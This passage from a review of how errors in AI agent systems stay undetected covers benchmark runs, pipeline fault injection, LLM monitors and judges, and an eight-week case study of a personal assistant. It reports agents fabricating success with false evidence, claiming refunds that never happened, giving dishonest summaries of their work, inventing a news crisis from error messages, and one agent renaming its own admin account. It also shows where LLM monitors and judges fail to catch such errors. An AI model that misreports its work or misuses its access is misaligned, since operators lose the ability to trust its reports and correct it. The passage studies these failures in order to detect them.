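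But the fall may have little to do with passing text along. The average scores published for the three models match those for the three positions to six decimal places, which means that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score may therefore have fallen because the last model makes fewer unsupported claims. Factual accuracy also fell slightly over the same three steps, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues found that 15% of the claims they tracked from one agent to the next were deleted or wrongly corrected, so some of the lower score came from agents saying less.

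### Branches, votes and second copies

Sending the same information along more than one path can also protect a pipeline. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested this on 100 web, software and office tasks by introducing 15,882 faults into the messages between agents. The faults made messages arrive late, incomplete, out of date, corrupted or not at all.

Workflows that ran in a single sequence completed 3.3% of the affected tasks, and those under a supervising agent completed 3.2%. A workflow with a branch, which sent the working agent's evidence directly to the final decision as well as through a verifier, completed 53.0%. Nearly all of the advantage came from faults that occurred after the paths split. The branch raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the message carrying the evidence to the verifier went missing, but changed it by less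 than one point when the fault came before the split. By design, the branch carried a clean copy of the evidence from before the researchers interfered.

The branch barely reduced silent failures, which Zhou and colleagues define as failed runs that continued past the fault without immediate rejection. These made up 17.6% of runs in the sequential workflow and 16.6% in the branched one. Because the branch prevented most other failures, the share of failures that were silent rose from 19% to 52%.

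Whether a failure was silent depended mostly on whether the next agent still received something it could process. No failures were silent when the evidence message never arrived, but 76.2% were silent when part of its content was missing. Some of these failures were mild. One run produced the correct final answer but counted as a failure because the verifier had accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

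In a smaller test of the branched workflow, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. An operator who watched only the success rate would not have seen a problem. Adding a check on the evidence removed these cases.

Rejecting evidence with that check helps only if the replacement is sound. In the sequential workflow, a combination of protections that could refetch the evidence rescued all 18 test runs when only the original message was corrupt, but rescued none when the same fault also affected the replacement.

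Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found a similar limit in more elaborate workflows. They planted factual errors in six workflows that answered questions requiring several documents, including parallel voting, debate and a mesh of connected agents. When the error entered through one agent's input, accuracy fell by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. When it was in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest of the three Qwen models was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points across the six workflows.

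The two studies are consistent once the source of the copies is clear, because extra paths help when at least one of them avoids the error.

### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Errors can go unnoticed even when the evidence is available, if no one looks at it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents notice defects in their own joint work, without planting any errors. A team of one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. A single agent did the same job for comparison.

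The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than those of single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models did not always make worse teams, however. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

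To find out why, the researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover it. Coders tended to stop after finishing their own module. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

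Across the five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the news task, and the 16% could be due to chance. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, which weakens even the 84% result as evidence that the behaviours caused the gap.

Review by a peer, a dedicated agent or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not work either.

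When one coder was named safety lead, with authority to change any file, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team. A safety specification written by the manager raised the share by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. A single agent did 24 points better than the ordinary team. The specification did not lead to more testing, and probably worked by making the coders more cautious. On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the combination closed about two thirds of the gap between the ordinary team and the single agent.

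The study used only Anthropic models, in teams with a fixed structure. But it identifies a cause of delay that better detectors would not fix. In the sepsis teams, often no agent ran a test even though the data for it were available.

### From stages to hours

A planted error does not always have an effect. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) describes an experiment on pipelines that retrieve documents and answer questions from them. Judges who did not know where the researchers had planted faults confirmed a fault at the intended stage in 345 of 634 runs. In some of the other runs, the fault may have had no effect. Counting every uncaught fault as dangerous will therefore overstate the risk.

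Results also depend on which errors are planted. *Sherlock* (2025) planted faults at different points of a workflow to decide which steps were worth an expensive check. It took the frequency of each type of fault from an earlier analysis of recorded runs, which makes the mixture more realistic. Singh and Pawar altered most figures by at least 15%, and acknowledge that they did not test errors below 5%, which may be more common in some fields. Their script also changed a figure after the Researcher had finished writing, so the new number could contradict the sentences around it. An agent that misreads a filing is more likely to use the same wrong number throughout. Both the size and the timing of the changes probably made the planted errors easier to catch than natural ones.

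These experiments record whether an error was caught and at which stage, but none measures detection latency in hours or days. Each agent in Singh and Pawar's later experiment took three to five seconds, so a false figure could get from the Researcher to an approved report in about 20 seconds. The test ended at approval. In a company, the report would then go to a reader, a database or another pipeline, and how long the error went unnoticed would depend on what happened next.

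The catch rates also cannot simply go into the formula for repeated checks, because a matching program that fails to recognise "$71.2 billion" will fail again every night until someone changes the program or the text. The boundary checks caught 77% of the errors within seconds, but the experiment sets no upper limit on how long the other 23% could go unnoticed.

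## Recorded agent runs: when errors enter and when they show

In recorded runs, agents made the errors on their own. Benchmarks, which are sets of standard tasks with automatic grading, produce thousands of these runs. Anyone can read a run from start to finish and look for the point where it went wrong and the first sign of the error.

### Errors enter early

Zhao and colleagues studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer's terminal. They combined seven models from 2025 with three scaffolds, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. This gave 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. In each failed run, labellers marked the decisive error, after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message.

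| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Point of no recovery | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median decisive error and the median point of no recovery are five steps apart in the table, but the median gap within a run was only one step, so subtracting one median from another can mislead. The two points coincided in 39% of failed runs, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps in which to recover. The figure of 16 covers only runs in which a sign appeared, so it overstates how visible failures were. "No recovery" describes what the agent did, and a person who stepped in later might still have saved the run.

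Zhao and colleagues attributed 58% of decisive errors to agents ignoring, forgetting or misreading information already available to them, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 31%, was an assumption the agent never verified.

In one such run, the task was to create a shared folder at a particular location and set its access rules. The agent tried to run a command with administrator rights using "sudo", but the command failed because that program was not on the computer. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission, and created the folder somewhere else. At the end it checked the access rules on this wrong folder and found them correct. The check relied on the same false assumption as the work, so it could not expose the error.

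Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in teams of agents. They analysed 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection in which teams answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. A separate instance of Anthropic's model Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, how it spread and what evidence there was against it. In the 88 Who&When runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run.

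The second number is large partly because Wang and colleagues define a symptom as the step at which the agents deliver the wrong final output or the run ends. An error that enters early will therefore almost always have a long gap, even if an attentive observer could have spotted it at once. The gap measures how much work the agents did after the error, whereas the first visible sign that Zhao and colleagues recorded is closer to the earliest point at which someone could have detected it.

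The median gap was 5.5 steps, the mean 17.9 and the longest 126. Most of the variation came from the type of system. The median was 18 steps in Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a coder and other agents through long tasks, and 5 in the shorter runs of CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a group of experts. Gaps tended to be longer for misread observations than for invented facts (8.5 steps against 5), though only ten runs began with a misreading.

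### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but none mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one run, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

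The contradiction was in text that these agents had already received, so they did not have to wait for a check to run or for a signal to stand out from months of normal variation. The last of the four waits, for someone to act, never ended.

Flagging a problem seldom helped. An agent, tool or verifier flagged one in 29 runs (31%), and in 14 others an agent only expressed doubt, for example by adding "please verify". A response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. No response fully removed the error, though four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false assumption behind it, and the agent repeated the same loop in another form.

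Wang and colleagues illustrate this kind of failure with a run from another collection, TheAgentCompany, which simulates a software company. An agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find a code repository, copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner" instead of searching for that colleague. It then sent a different colleague its question, addressed to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with the repository not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

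Two of the screens the agent saw contained evidence of the mistake. But colleagues are often slow to answer, so an observer who read any single status report from the agent would have had little reason to worry. A simple limit on consecutive waiting turns would have stopped the run.

All 95 runs in the main sample failed, which makes some of the results look worse than they are. If an agent had noticed and repaired its error in time, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The finding that no response removed the error therefore follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose the runs, and it cannot be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves.

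Zhao and colleagues also examined 610 successful coding runs, which give some idea of what is missing. In about 433 of them (71%), the agent had recovered from at least one error. Together with the 1,184 failures, that makes about 1,617 runs with an error, of which 27% succeeded. The successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for the failed attempts, but the errors in successful runs may simply have been easier to fix.

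Zhao and colleagues also report that successful agents responded to error signals far more often than failed ones (92% against 37%), although both groups received such signals at about the same rate. Some of the difference is probably real, but the comparison favours successful runs because it counts only responses before the point of no recovery. Successful runs never reach that point, so their agents had the whole run in which to respond, while failed agents had a median of about 12 steps.

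Hindsight may also have affected the annotations, because Claude knew that every run it annotated for Wang and colleagues had failed. A remark that looks like a clear warning afterwards may have been one of many ambiguous remarks at the time. Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 records, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with those records.

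### Watching a run as it happens

Zhao and colleagues tested how much of this a monitor can detect without knowing how a run ends. They cut off 600 runs, half failed and half successful, at various points and gave each partial run to a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to judge whether the agent had already passed the point of no recovery.

It recognised 18.2% of the cases in which the agent had passed that point when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. Its alerts were correct 82% of the time, but they came late. It raised an alert before the point of no recovery in only 4–9% of failures.

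The requirements mattered most for errors that look like normal work, because without them the monitor has nothing to compare the run with. When an agent ignored an instruction, the monitor caught 3% of cases without the requirements and 22% with them. For false assumptions, the figures were 15% and 32%. The detection rate for problems with the computer environment barely changed (38% and 42%), because repeated error messages are visible without the requirements.

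The monitor's 82% precision would be lower in a workflow where most runs succeed. It raised false alarms in 2–3% of cases on early parts of successful runs. Suppose it checks each of 1,000 runs once, and 50 of them are failing. It would flag about 14 of the failing runs and, at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, about 24 of the 950 good ones, so more than half of its alerts would be false alarms.

Agents' behavior after the point of no recovery makes later detection harder. Only 18% of the failed runs stopped soon afterwards. In 26%, the agent at some stage fabricated success, claiming a result and backing it with false evidence. This usually began at or after the point of no recovery. The agent's final report is therefore least reliable in the runs where an operator most needs it. Wu found errors turning into plausible stories in a live system too.

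### False claims of success

An agent can mislead without fabricating evidence, by claiming to have done something it has not. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success". In one example, an airline agent tells a traveller that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. One language model plays the customer and another plays the agent, and a program compares the final state of the system with the state the task should have produced. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 36% ended in a false claim of success and 44% in an admission of failure or a transfer to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

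False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where agents also failed less often overall. It occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs and 0.4% of all telecom runs.

Advani's suggested explanation is that the telecom customer can check the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, so the customer has to trust the agent's report that a refund has gone through. In the telecom tasks, the customer and the agent can both access parts of the system. A customer whose phone still has no connection can tell the agent so before the conversation ends. That observation is an independent record in the sense used earlier.

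The data cannot confirm this explanation because they cover only one telecom domain, with 15 false successes, and troubleshooting a phone differs from booking a flight in many other ways. Advani also identified claims by searching the agent's last message for set phrases, several of which concern refunds, reservations and cancellations, so the search may have missed some claims about a repaired connection.

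More broadly, the labels may count truthful reports as false successes. A person who checked 200 labels agreed with 91.5% of them, so the search did find confident closing messages. But a run fails if the final state is wrong in any respect, so an agent that makes a refund against the airline's rules and truthfully reports it could also be labeled a false success.

False success also varied widely by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to argue in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. Newer models may do better. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, though that test is not comparable with Advani's.

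A status field can be just as uninformative as a closing message. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and other personal apps, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs Advani examined recorded "success" every time, whatever the outcome. The other two sometimes recorded a failure, but 76% of their failed runs that had an entry were still marked "success". These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o.

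Sometimes no agent produces the final answer. Wang and colleagues searched the raw text of all 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When for a single error code and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer itself. Who&When's annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs.

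### What LLM judges missed

Many operators would ask an LLM judge to find such cases. Advani tested five judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on tau2-bench runs and measured their AUROC, which here is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 0.64, when it could not see the agent's closing message. With the message included, it scored 0.58. In another test, the judges received the full task specification, including a list of the actions the agent should have taken. They could have compared this list with the recorded actions, but the best score was still only 0.63.

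Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, both groups of failed runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the false successes as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than the honest failures. A judge that considered only the agent's actions would have rated the two groups about the same.

Advani's other test of judges, on AppWorld, is much weaker evidence. The best reported AUROC was 0.54, but the test set contained only false successes and honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was always "no", so a perfect judge would have been equally sure about both groups and scored about 0.5.

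A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It was trained on labelled examples to recognize words and word pairs typical of false success, and it scores each run by the ones it contains. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks outside its training data and took about a millisecond per run. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

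Advani compares this 72% with 13% for the best judge, which exaggerates the gap. The published catch rates and precision imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags only 10% of all runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC scores do not depend on the share of false successes in this way, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

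Some of the program's remaining advantage may come from how the runs were labeled. A run with a phrase such as "I cannot" in its closing message could not be labeled a false success, but it could still be a real one, for instance if the agent was right to refuse. The program could score higher by learning this rule. However, Advani found that hiding the 30 most informative terms made almost no difference, and that the program still did well without the closing message. These results make it unlikely that the labels explain the whole advantage, though both tests used tasks that also appeared in the training data.

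The program also depends on local vocabulary. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69. A hundred labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought a simple version back to 0.83. So someone has to find a hundred false successes by other means before the program works well in a new business. The program recognises a style of writing instead of checking what happened, so a new model with a different style could make it less accurate without warning.

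### Damage that builds up in documents

An agent's report that it split a file in two can be true even if the agent also altered figures that nobody asked it to touch. DELEGATE-52, a benchmark from Microsoft, measures this kind of damage in documents from 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation.

The method uses round trips, in which a model edits a document and then receives an instruction to reverse the edit. A perfect model would return the original. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, a program written for that type of document compares the result with the original. It compares content, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and ignores layout. Nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit, because the original serves as the reference.

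By the end, three of the strongest models of early 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Microsoft's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gives a range of 19–34% for strong models. Python code was an exception, losing less than 1% on average.

Most of the damage came in a few large drops, although the average makes the decline look steady. Round trips that lost at least ten percentage points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. By the last edit, at least one such drop had occurred in 38% of the documents that Gemini 3.1 Pro handled and 55% of those that GPT-5.4 handled. Between the drops, the models often preserved the document almost perfectly.

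This pattern undermines two common ways of building trust in an agent. One is to supervise the first few edits closely and then relax. GPT-5.4 had preserved 94% of the content after two edits, but only 72% after 20. The other is to spot-check an occasional edit, which will usually be clean. Comparing the current document with an old copy would be safer, because damage from any earlier edit remains in the document.

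How long an error goes unnoticed also depends on the type of damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it. A program that counts rows or sections can detect deletions but not altered values.

Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test and says real products can limit the damage by checking the work between steps. Twenty edits without human review is a demanding case, though an automated workflow may well run for longer. Models newer than those tested probably preserve more content, since the share that survived rose from 15% to 72% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

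The losses arise when models are asked to change the text. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), strong models passed information along a chain with instructions to preserve it. After six handovers, at least 97% of the answers to questions about the content were still recoverable. Handovers therefore need not damage text if the agents are strong and only have to pass it on. The agents in Singh and Pawar's pipeline also had to calculate and summarise, and their errors became harder to detect along the way. But an agent that copies text faithfully will also copy any errors already in it, such as a wrong figure.

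### Comparing an agent's claim with the actual state

Comparing an agent's report with the system's records is the more dependable of two signals that these studies suggest could shorten the delay. Tau2-bench grades runs by comparing states, which let Advani identify false successes that the judges missed.

The benchmark specifies the correct final state, which a real operator does not have. But an operator can still check whether the reported action took place. If an agent reports a refund of $686, a program can search the payment records for one. The program does not need to understand the conversation, so confident wording does not affect the result. For records that update immediately, the check could run seconds after the claim. Advani recommends such direct checks where the stakes are high, but did not test one.

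Such a check would catch actions that never happened. It would miss a forbidden refund that the agent truthfully reported, because catching that requires the airline's rules. It would also miss damage to a part of a document that the agent did not mention, because catching that requires a copy of the document from before the edit.

The agent must also be unable to alter the record. In the company chat, a program that searched for a user named Alex Turner would have found one, because the agent had given its own account that name. Checking who had received the message would have exposed the mistake.

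Some work leaves no state to compare. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents changed nothing in any shared or outside system, and most of the agents were answering questions. The nearest equivalent to comparing states is to recheck the web page or file on which the agent based a belief. Claude judged that this could have exposed the error in 43% of the runs.

### Having a separate judge read the unused evidence

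The other signal comes from a judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored. Claude assessed that evidence of the error was there for such a judge to read in 74% of the runs, a larger share than any other control Wang and colleagues considered could have reached. Nobody reran the tasks with a judge in place, so 74% is closer to an upper limit than to a measured detection rate.

The other studies suggest that the actual rate would be much lower. The monitor that Zhao and colleagues tested recognised 29% of the runs that had passed the point of no recovery, and Advani's judges were only a little better than chance. Claude found contradicting evidence in 72% of the runs it read, but it had been told that each one had failed, whereas a live judge has to work out whether anything has gone wrong.

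Judges might do better with a narrower question. Advani's judges had to give a verdict on the whole task, and even a checklist did not improve the best score. None of these studies asked a judge to search the record for contradictions to one belief at a time, which is closer to what Wang and colleagues have in mind. The judge should also read the task's requirements, given how much they helped Zhao and colleagues' monitor.

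A judge can also do harm if the agent has to obey it. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes tests in which a separate system, Jev, decided whether an agent's work was acceptable or needed revision. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Jev raised the success rate of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60% to 66%. It lowered the rate of a much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, from 88% to 81%, and four other models also did worse with it. Jev rightly rejected a cell that contained a formula instead of a value in one task, but in another it wrongly rejected cells that were meant to be blank.

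One likely reason for the difference is that a weaker agent makes more errors for a judge to find. Without Jev, 40% of the small model's answers were wrong, compared with 12% of the stronger model's, so a mistaken rejection was much more likely to affect a correct answer from the stronger model. An operator who mainly wants to learn of errors early could send Jev's objections to a person instead of back to the agent. A mistaken objection would then take some of that person's time but leave the correct answer unchanged.

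## One agent system in daily use, followed for eight weeks

A program grades a benchmark run when it ends, after minutes or hours, but nobody grades an assistant that sends its owner a digest every evening, so its errors can last until someone happens to notice them. Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (June 2026) follows a personal assistant of this kind that had been running continuously since March. Over eight weeks, Wu fully documented the causes of 22 silent failures in it.

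The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs, including nightly summaries of saved notes, evening digests and weekly reviews, on models from eight providers. Wu had 4,286 unit tests, each covering one small piece of code, and 827 governance checks, which look for violations of system-wide rules. These tests and checks kept passing through most of the incidents.

All of this evidence comes from one system, one operating system and one human operator, who worked with Anthropic's model Claude. The operator and Claude classified the incidents without an independent labeller, and Claude also helped write the incident accounts and the manuscript. Wu published the accounts and the code, so other people can check the dates and counts, but it is harder to check whether the stated causes are correct. A bigger limitation is that Wu counted only silent failures that someone had since discovered. The assistant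 was only about three months old when the study came out, so a failure could hardly have gone unnoticed for much longer than 60 days, the top of Wu's range.

### Five mechanisms

Wu sorts the incidents by the mechanism that kept them quiet.

| Mechanism | Example | How long the silence lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the platform | Code passes its tests during development but fails on the machine where it has to work | Until the code ran on the real machine, or 7 days when a quirk stopped a monitor |
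| Wrong assumptions in the design | A program reads a model's output by line number, so one missing line shifts every later field | Until a user noticed a garbled message |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | Three components in turn shorten an error message until only "502: Bad Gateway" is left | 2 days for this case, months for a set of empty checks |
| Fabrication | A failed weekly review sends out leftover headings as if they were a review | Weeks |
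| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | The operating system blocks a backup and also the tools for investigating it | 13 hours to 60 days |

The last group is the largest, with eight incidents. In its 13-hour case, the user's messages got no reply although every component was working as designed. The assistant was built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, which reserves a file called HEARTBEAT.md for tasks that the agent should check periodically. According to OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template*, users who want no such checks should leave the file empty or put only comments in it. After finishing a task, Wu's agent wrote "task complete" notes there. The notes switched on a routine in which the model answers with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needs attention, and another component deletes that acknowledgement from outgoing messages.

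### How error messages became a news story

Wu considers fabrication the most dangerous of the five mechanisms. The main example began with a single malformed character:

1. A scraped note contained the character, and a program that was sending notes to a model stopped partway through writing its request.
2. The receiving software rejected the incomplete request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
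3. The job's logging function printed this message to the channel that carried results, so the job stored it as if it were a finding from the notes.
4. A second model call, which had to find common themes across about 290 notes, received a store full of these messages. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models).
5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

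A three-character change that sent log messages to a separate channel would have prevented the failure. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". Unlike a gray failure, which the user can see, this one reached the user as a fluent report with no sign of a fault.

Ordinary code can also produce these errors. When the model call failed, a line filter produced the weekly review in the table, but the job recorded in its status file that a model had written it.

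In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured how often a failed tool leads an agent to state something false. They gave four models 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail in each of 2,100 runs. In 17% of the runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for Llama 3.1 8B. The type of failure mattered more than the model. Agents fabricated in 38% of runs when the tool returned only part of the data, and in 15% when the operating system denied access. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

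These results suggest that an explicit error message should usually lead to an honest report, yet Wu's model got error messages and invented a crisis. This is probably because the agents in the experiment made the failed call themselves and saw the error as its result, while Wu's model found the error text in a place reserved for findings. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. But when Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned, misleading partial data still produced about twice as many fabrications as a plain refusal (35% against 16%).

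Wu responded partly by adding warnings against invention to the prompts of all nine jobs that call a model. In one job, the suspicious phrases that the warnings targeted fell by 53–92%, but this measures only wording, and the job could still have been inventing things in other words. In Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, an instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17% to 14% but did not lower the rate for partial data (38% before, 40% after). Such an instruction doesn't help when the model fails to detect that data is missing.

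### The 60-day backup failure

In the longest entry in Wu's record, backups to an external drive failed for 60 days. Wu and Claude considered six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection, none of which fit the data. The cause was a macOS privacy rule that prevents programs started by the scheduler cron from reading the whole disk unless the user has granted them access.

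The same rule applied to the diagnostic tools. When refused, they returned empty results instead of a warning, and the diagnosis software recorded "normal/empty". Running the same tools again could therefore never have exposed the cause. The operating system's audit log, an independent record in the sense used earlier, exposed it. The tools now record a refusal separately from an empty result.

A model had already suggested something close to the answer. A system alert had entered the chat history, and when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions to give cron "Full Disk Access". Wu still counts this as a fabrication because the model had no grounds for it.

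Sixty days overstates how long the backup failure went unnoticed. That figure includes several weeks spent testing explanations for a failure the operators already knew about, and Wu elsewhere calls it a 60-day investigation. The case also fits badly with Wu's statement that silent failures take ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair.

### Sixty-seven checks that checked nothing

The governance checks also failed silently. Wu's audit program read the code for each check from one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For each of these, the program ran an empty instruction, got no error and recorded a pass. This went on for months and affected about 8% of the governance checks. A separate bug hid checks that crashed. The audit's summary counted only checks marked "fail", so it reported that every rule held even though some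 checks had crashed.

Wu found the empty checks while adding a new check. The procedure was to break the rule on purpose and confirm that the check failed, but the new check did not fail.

The same problem occurs in much older software. In *Rotten Green Tests* (2019), Delplanque, Ducasse and colleagues examined 19,905 tests from mature projects written in the programming language Pharo. They found 294 passing tests (1.5%) with assertions that never ran. Assertions are the statements that do the testing. Some of these tests had been like this for at least five years. The researchers' tool sometimes flags sound tests, so the true share may be a little lower.

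An empty check can be worse than none, since a row of passes discourages anyone from looking further.

### Who noticed

Wu estimates that about 70% of the incidents, or roughly 15 of the 22, were noticed because a person read the assistant's output as an ordinary user would. The first sign was often a vague complaint that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu turned this kind of reading into a weekly half-hour session, with no coding allowed, to review alert noise, delays, information density and reply quality. Wu says these sessions kept finding more problems than the automatic checks did.

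The unit tests caught almost nothing, but Wu points out that this is largely because of how the incidents were selected, since a failure that a test caught never became a silent incident. The same selection inflates the 70%. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024, including those that monitors caught. People reported 38% of the incidents in generative-AI services and 14% in other cloud services. This suggests that monitors miss more in AI services, many of which used monitors adapted from other kinds of service. However, nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which may account for part of the gap.

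*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) gives some idea of how common silent failures are, because its log was not limited to them. Meiklejohn recorded 64 incidents in a live-music app that AI agents were building, and classed 13 of them (20%) as silent. One background job was down for 48 hours before anyone noticed. Several other times, Meiklejohn discovered a fault by opening the app during a concert and seeing the show still listed as "scheduled". Like Wu's, this log was kept by one person who was paying close attention, and less interested users might notice failures later.

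People who read the output can find most of the incidents and still miss some of those that last longest. For example, no digest would have shown that 67 checks were empty.

Wu also reviewed 15 past incidents to see whether the audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. The finding that it would have prevented none has the same weakness as the unit test result, because the sample leaves out incidents that the audit did prevent.

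Wu judged that, for 13 of the 15, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of future failures of the same class. This is an assessment of coverage, not a count of repeats that the checks stopped. A later exercise with 16 deliberate breakages, ten of which replayed known incidents, provides better evidence. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added more to cover the breakages they had missed.

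Without such checks, errors soon recurred. Two days after Wu added a missing line of code to one script, an automatic tool left the same line out of eight others.

### Does silence grow with distance from an observer?

Wu attributes the differences in latency mainly to the "observational distance" mentioned earlier and says code complexity has little to do with them. Several incidents fit this explanation. The failure to answer messages, which affected the user directly, lasted 13 hours, and the evening digest failure lasted two days. A monitor that nothing else monitored stayed down for seven days. The empty checks, which no person or program examined, continued for months.

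The fabricated weekly review is harder to explain by distance. A person received it, so the distance was about as short as it could be, yet it passed casual inspection for weeks. Part of the reason may be that a weekly job gives the reader few chances to notice a problem, since three weeks would produce only three bad reviews. The other reason is that the reviews looked plausible. Distance explains how long an error takes to reach an observer, but not whether the observer will recognise it.

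The reasoning may also be circular. Wu worked out the mechanisms after the incidents, already knowing how long each error had gone unnoticed, and a long delay is itself a reason to conclude that no observer was near. A proper test would first rate how far each part of a system is from an observer, and then plant errors in those parts.

The claim about complexity is even weaker. Wu writes that no individual failing part was complex and that every incident arose from a combination of simple parts. If so, the data contain no complex parts to compare with the simple ones.

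### Remedies that bear on detection time

Someone now tests every new check in Wu's system by deliberately introducing the violation it is meant to catch, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then undoing the change. Besides the 67 empty checks, this exposed checks that searched for a piece of text and found it in their own code. Of Wu's remedies, this has the best support, because it found real faults that every audit had missed. But it shows only that a check catches the violation someone thought of, at the time of the test. A later configuration change could disable the check.

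A monitor that has stopped running sends no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. Wu's monitor therefore updates a heartbeat file at regular intervals, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file is too old. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* describes a variant that tests the whole alerting path, in which an alert fires constantly and an outside service notifies someone if it stops receiving that alert.

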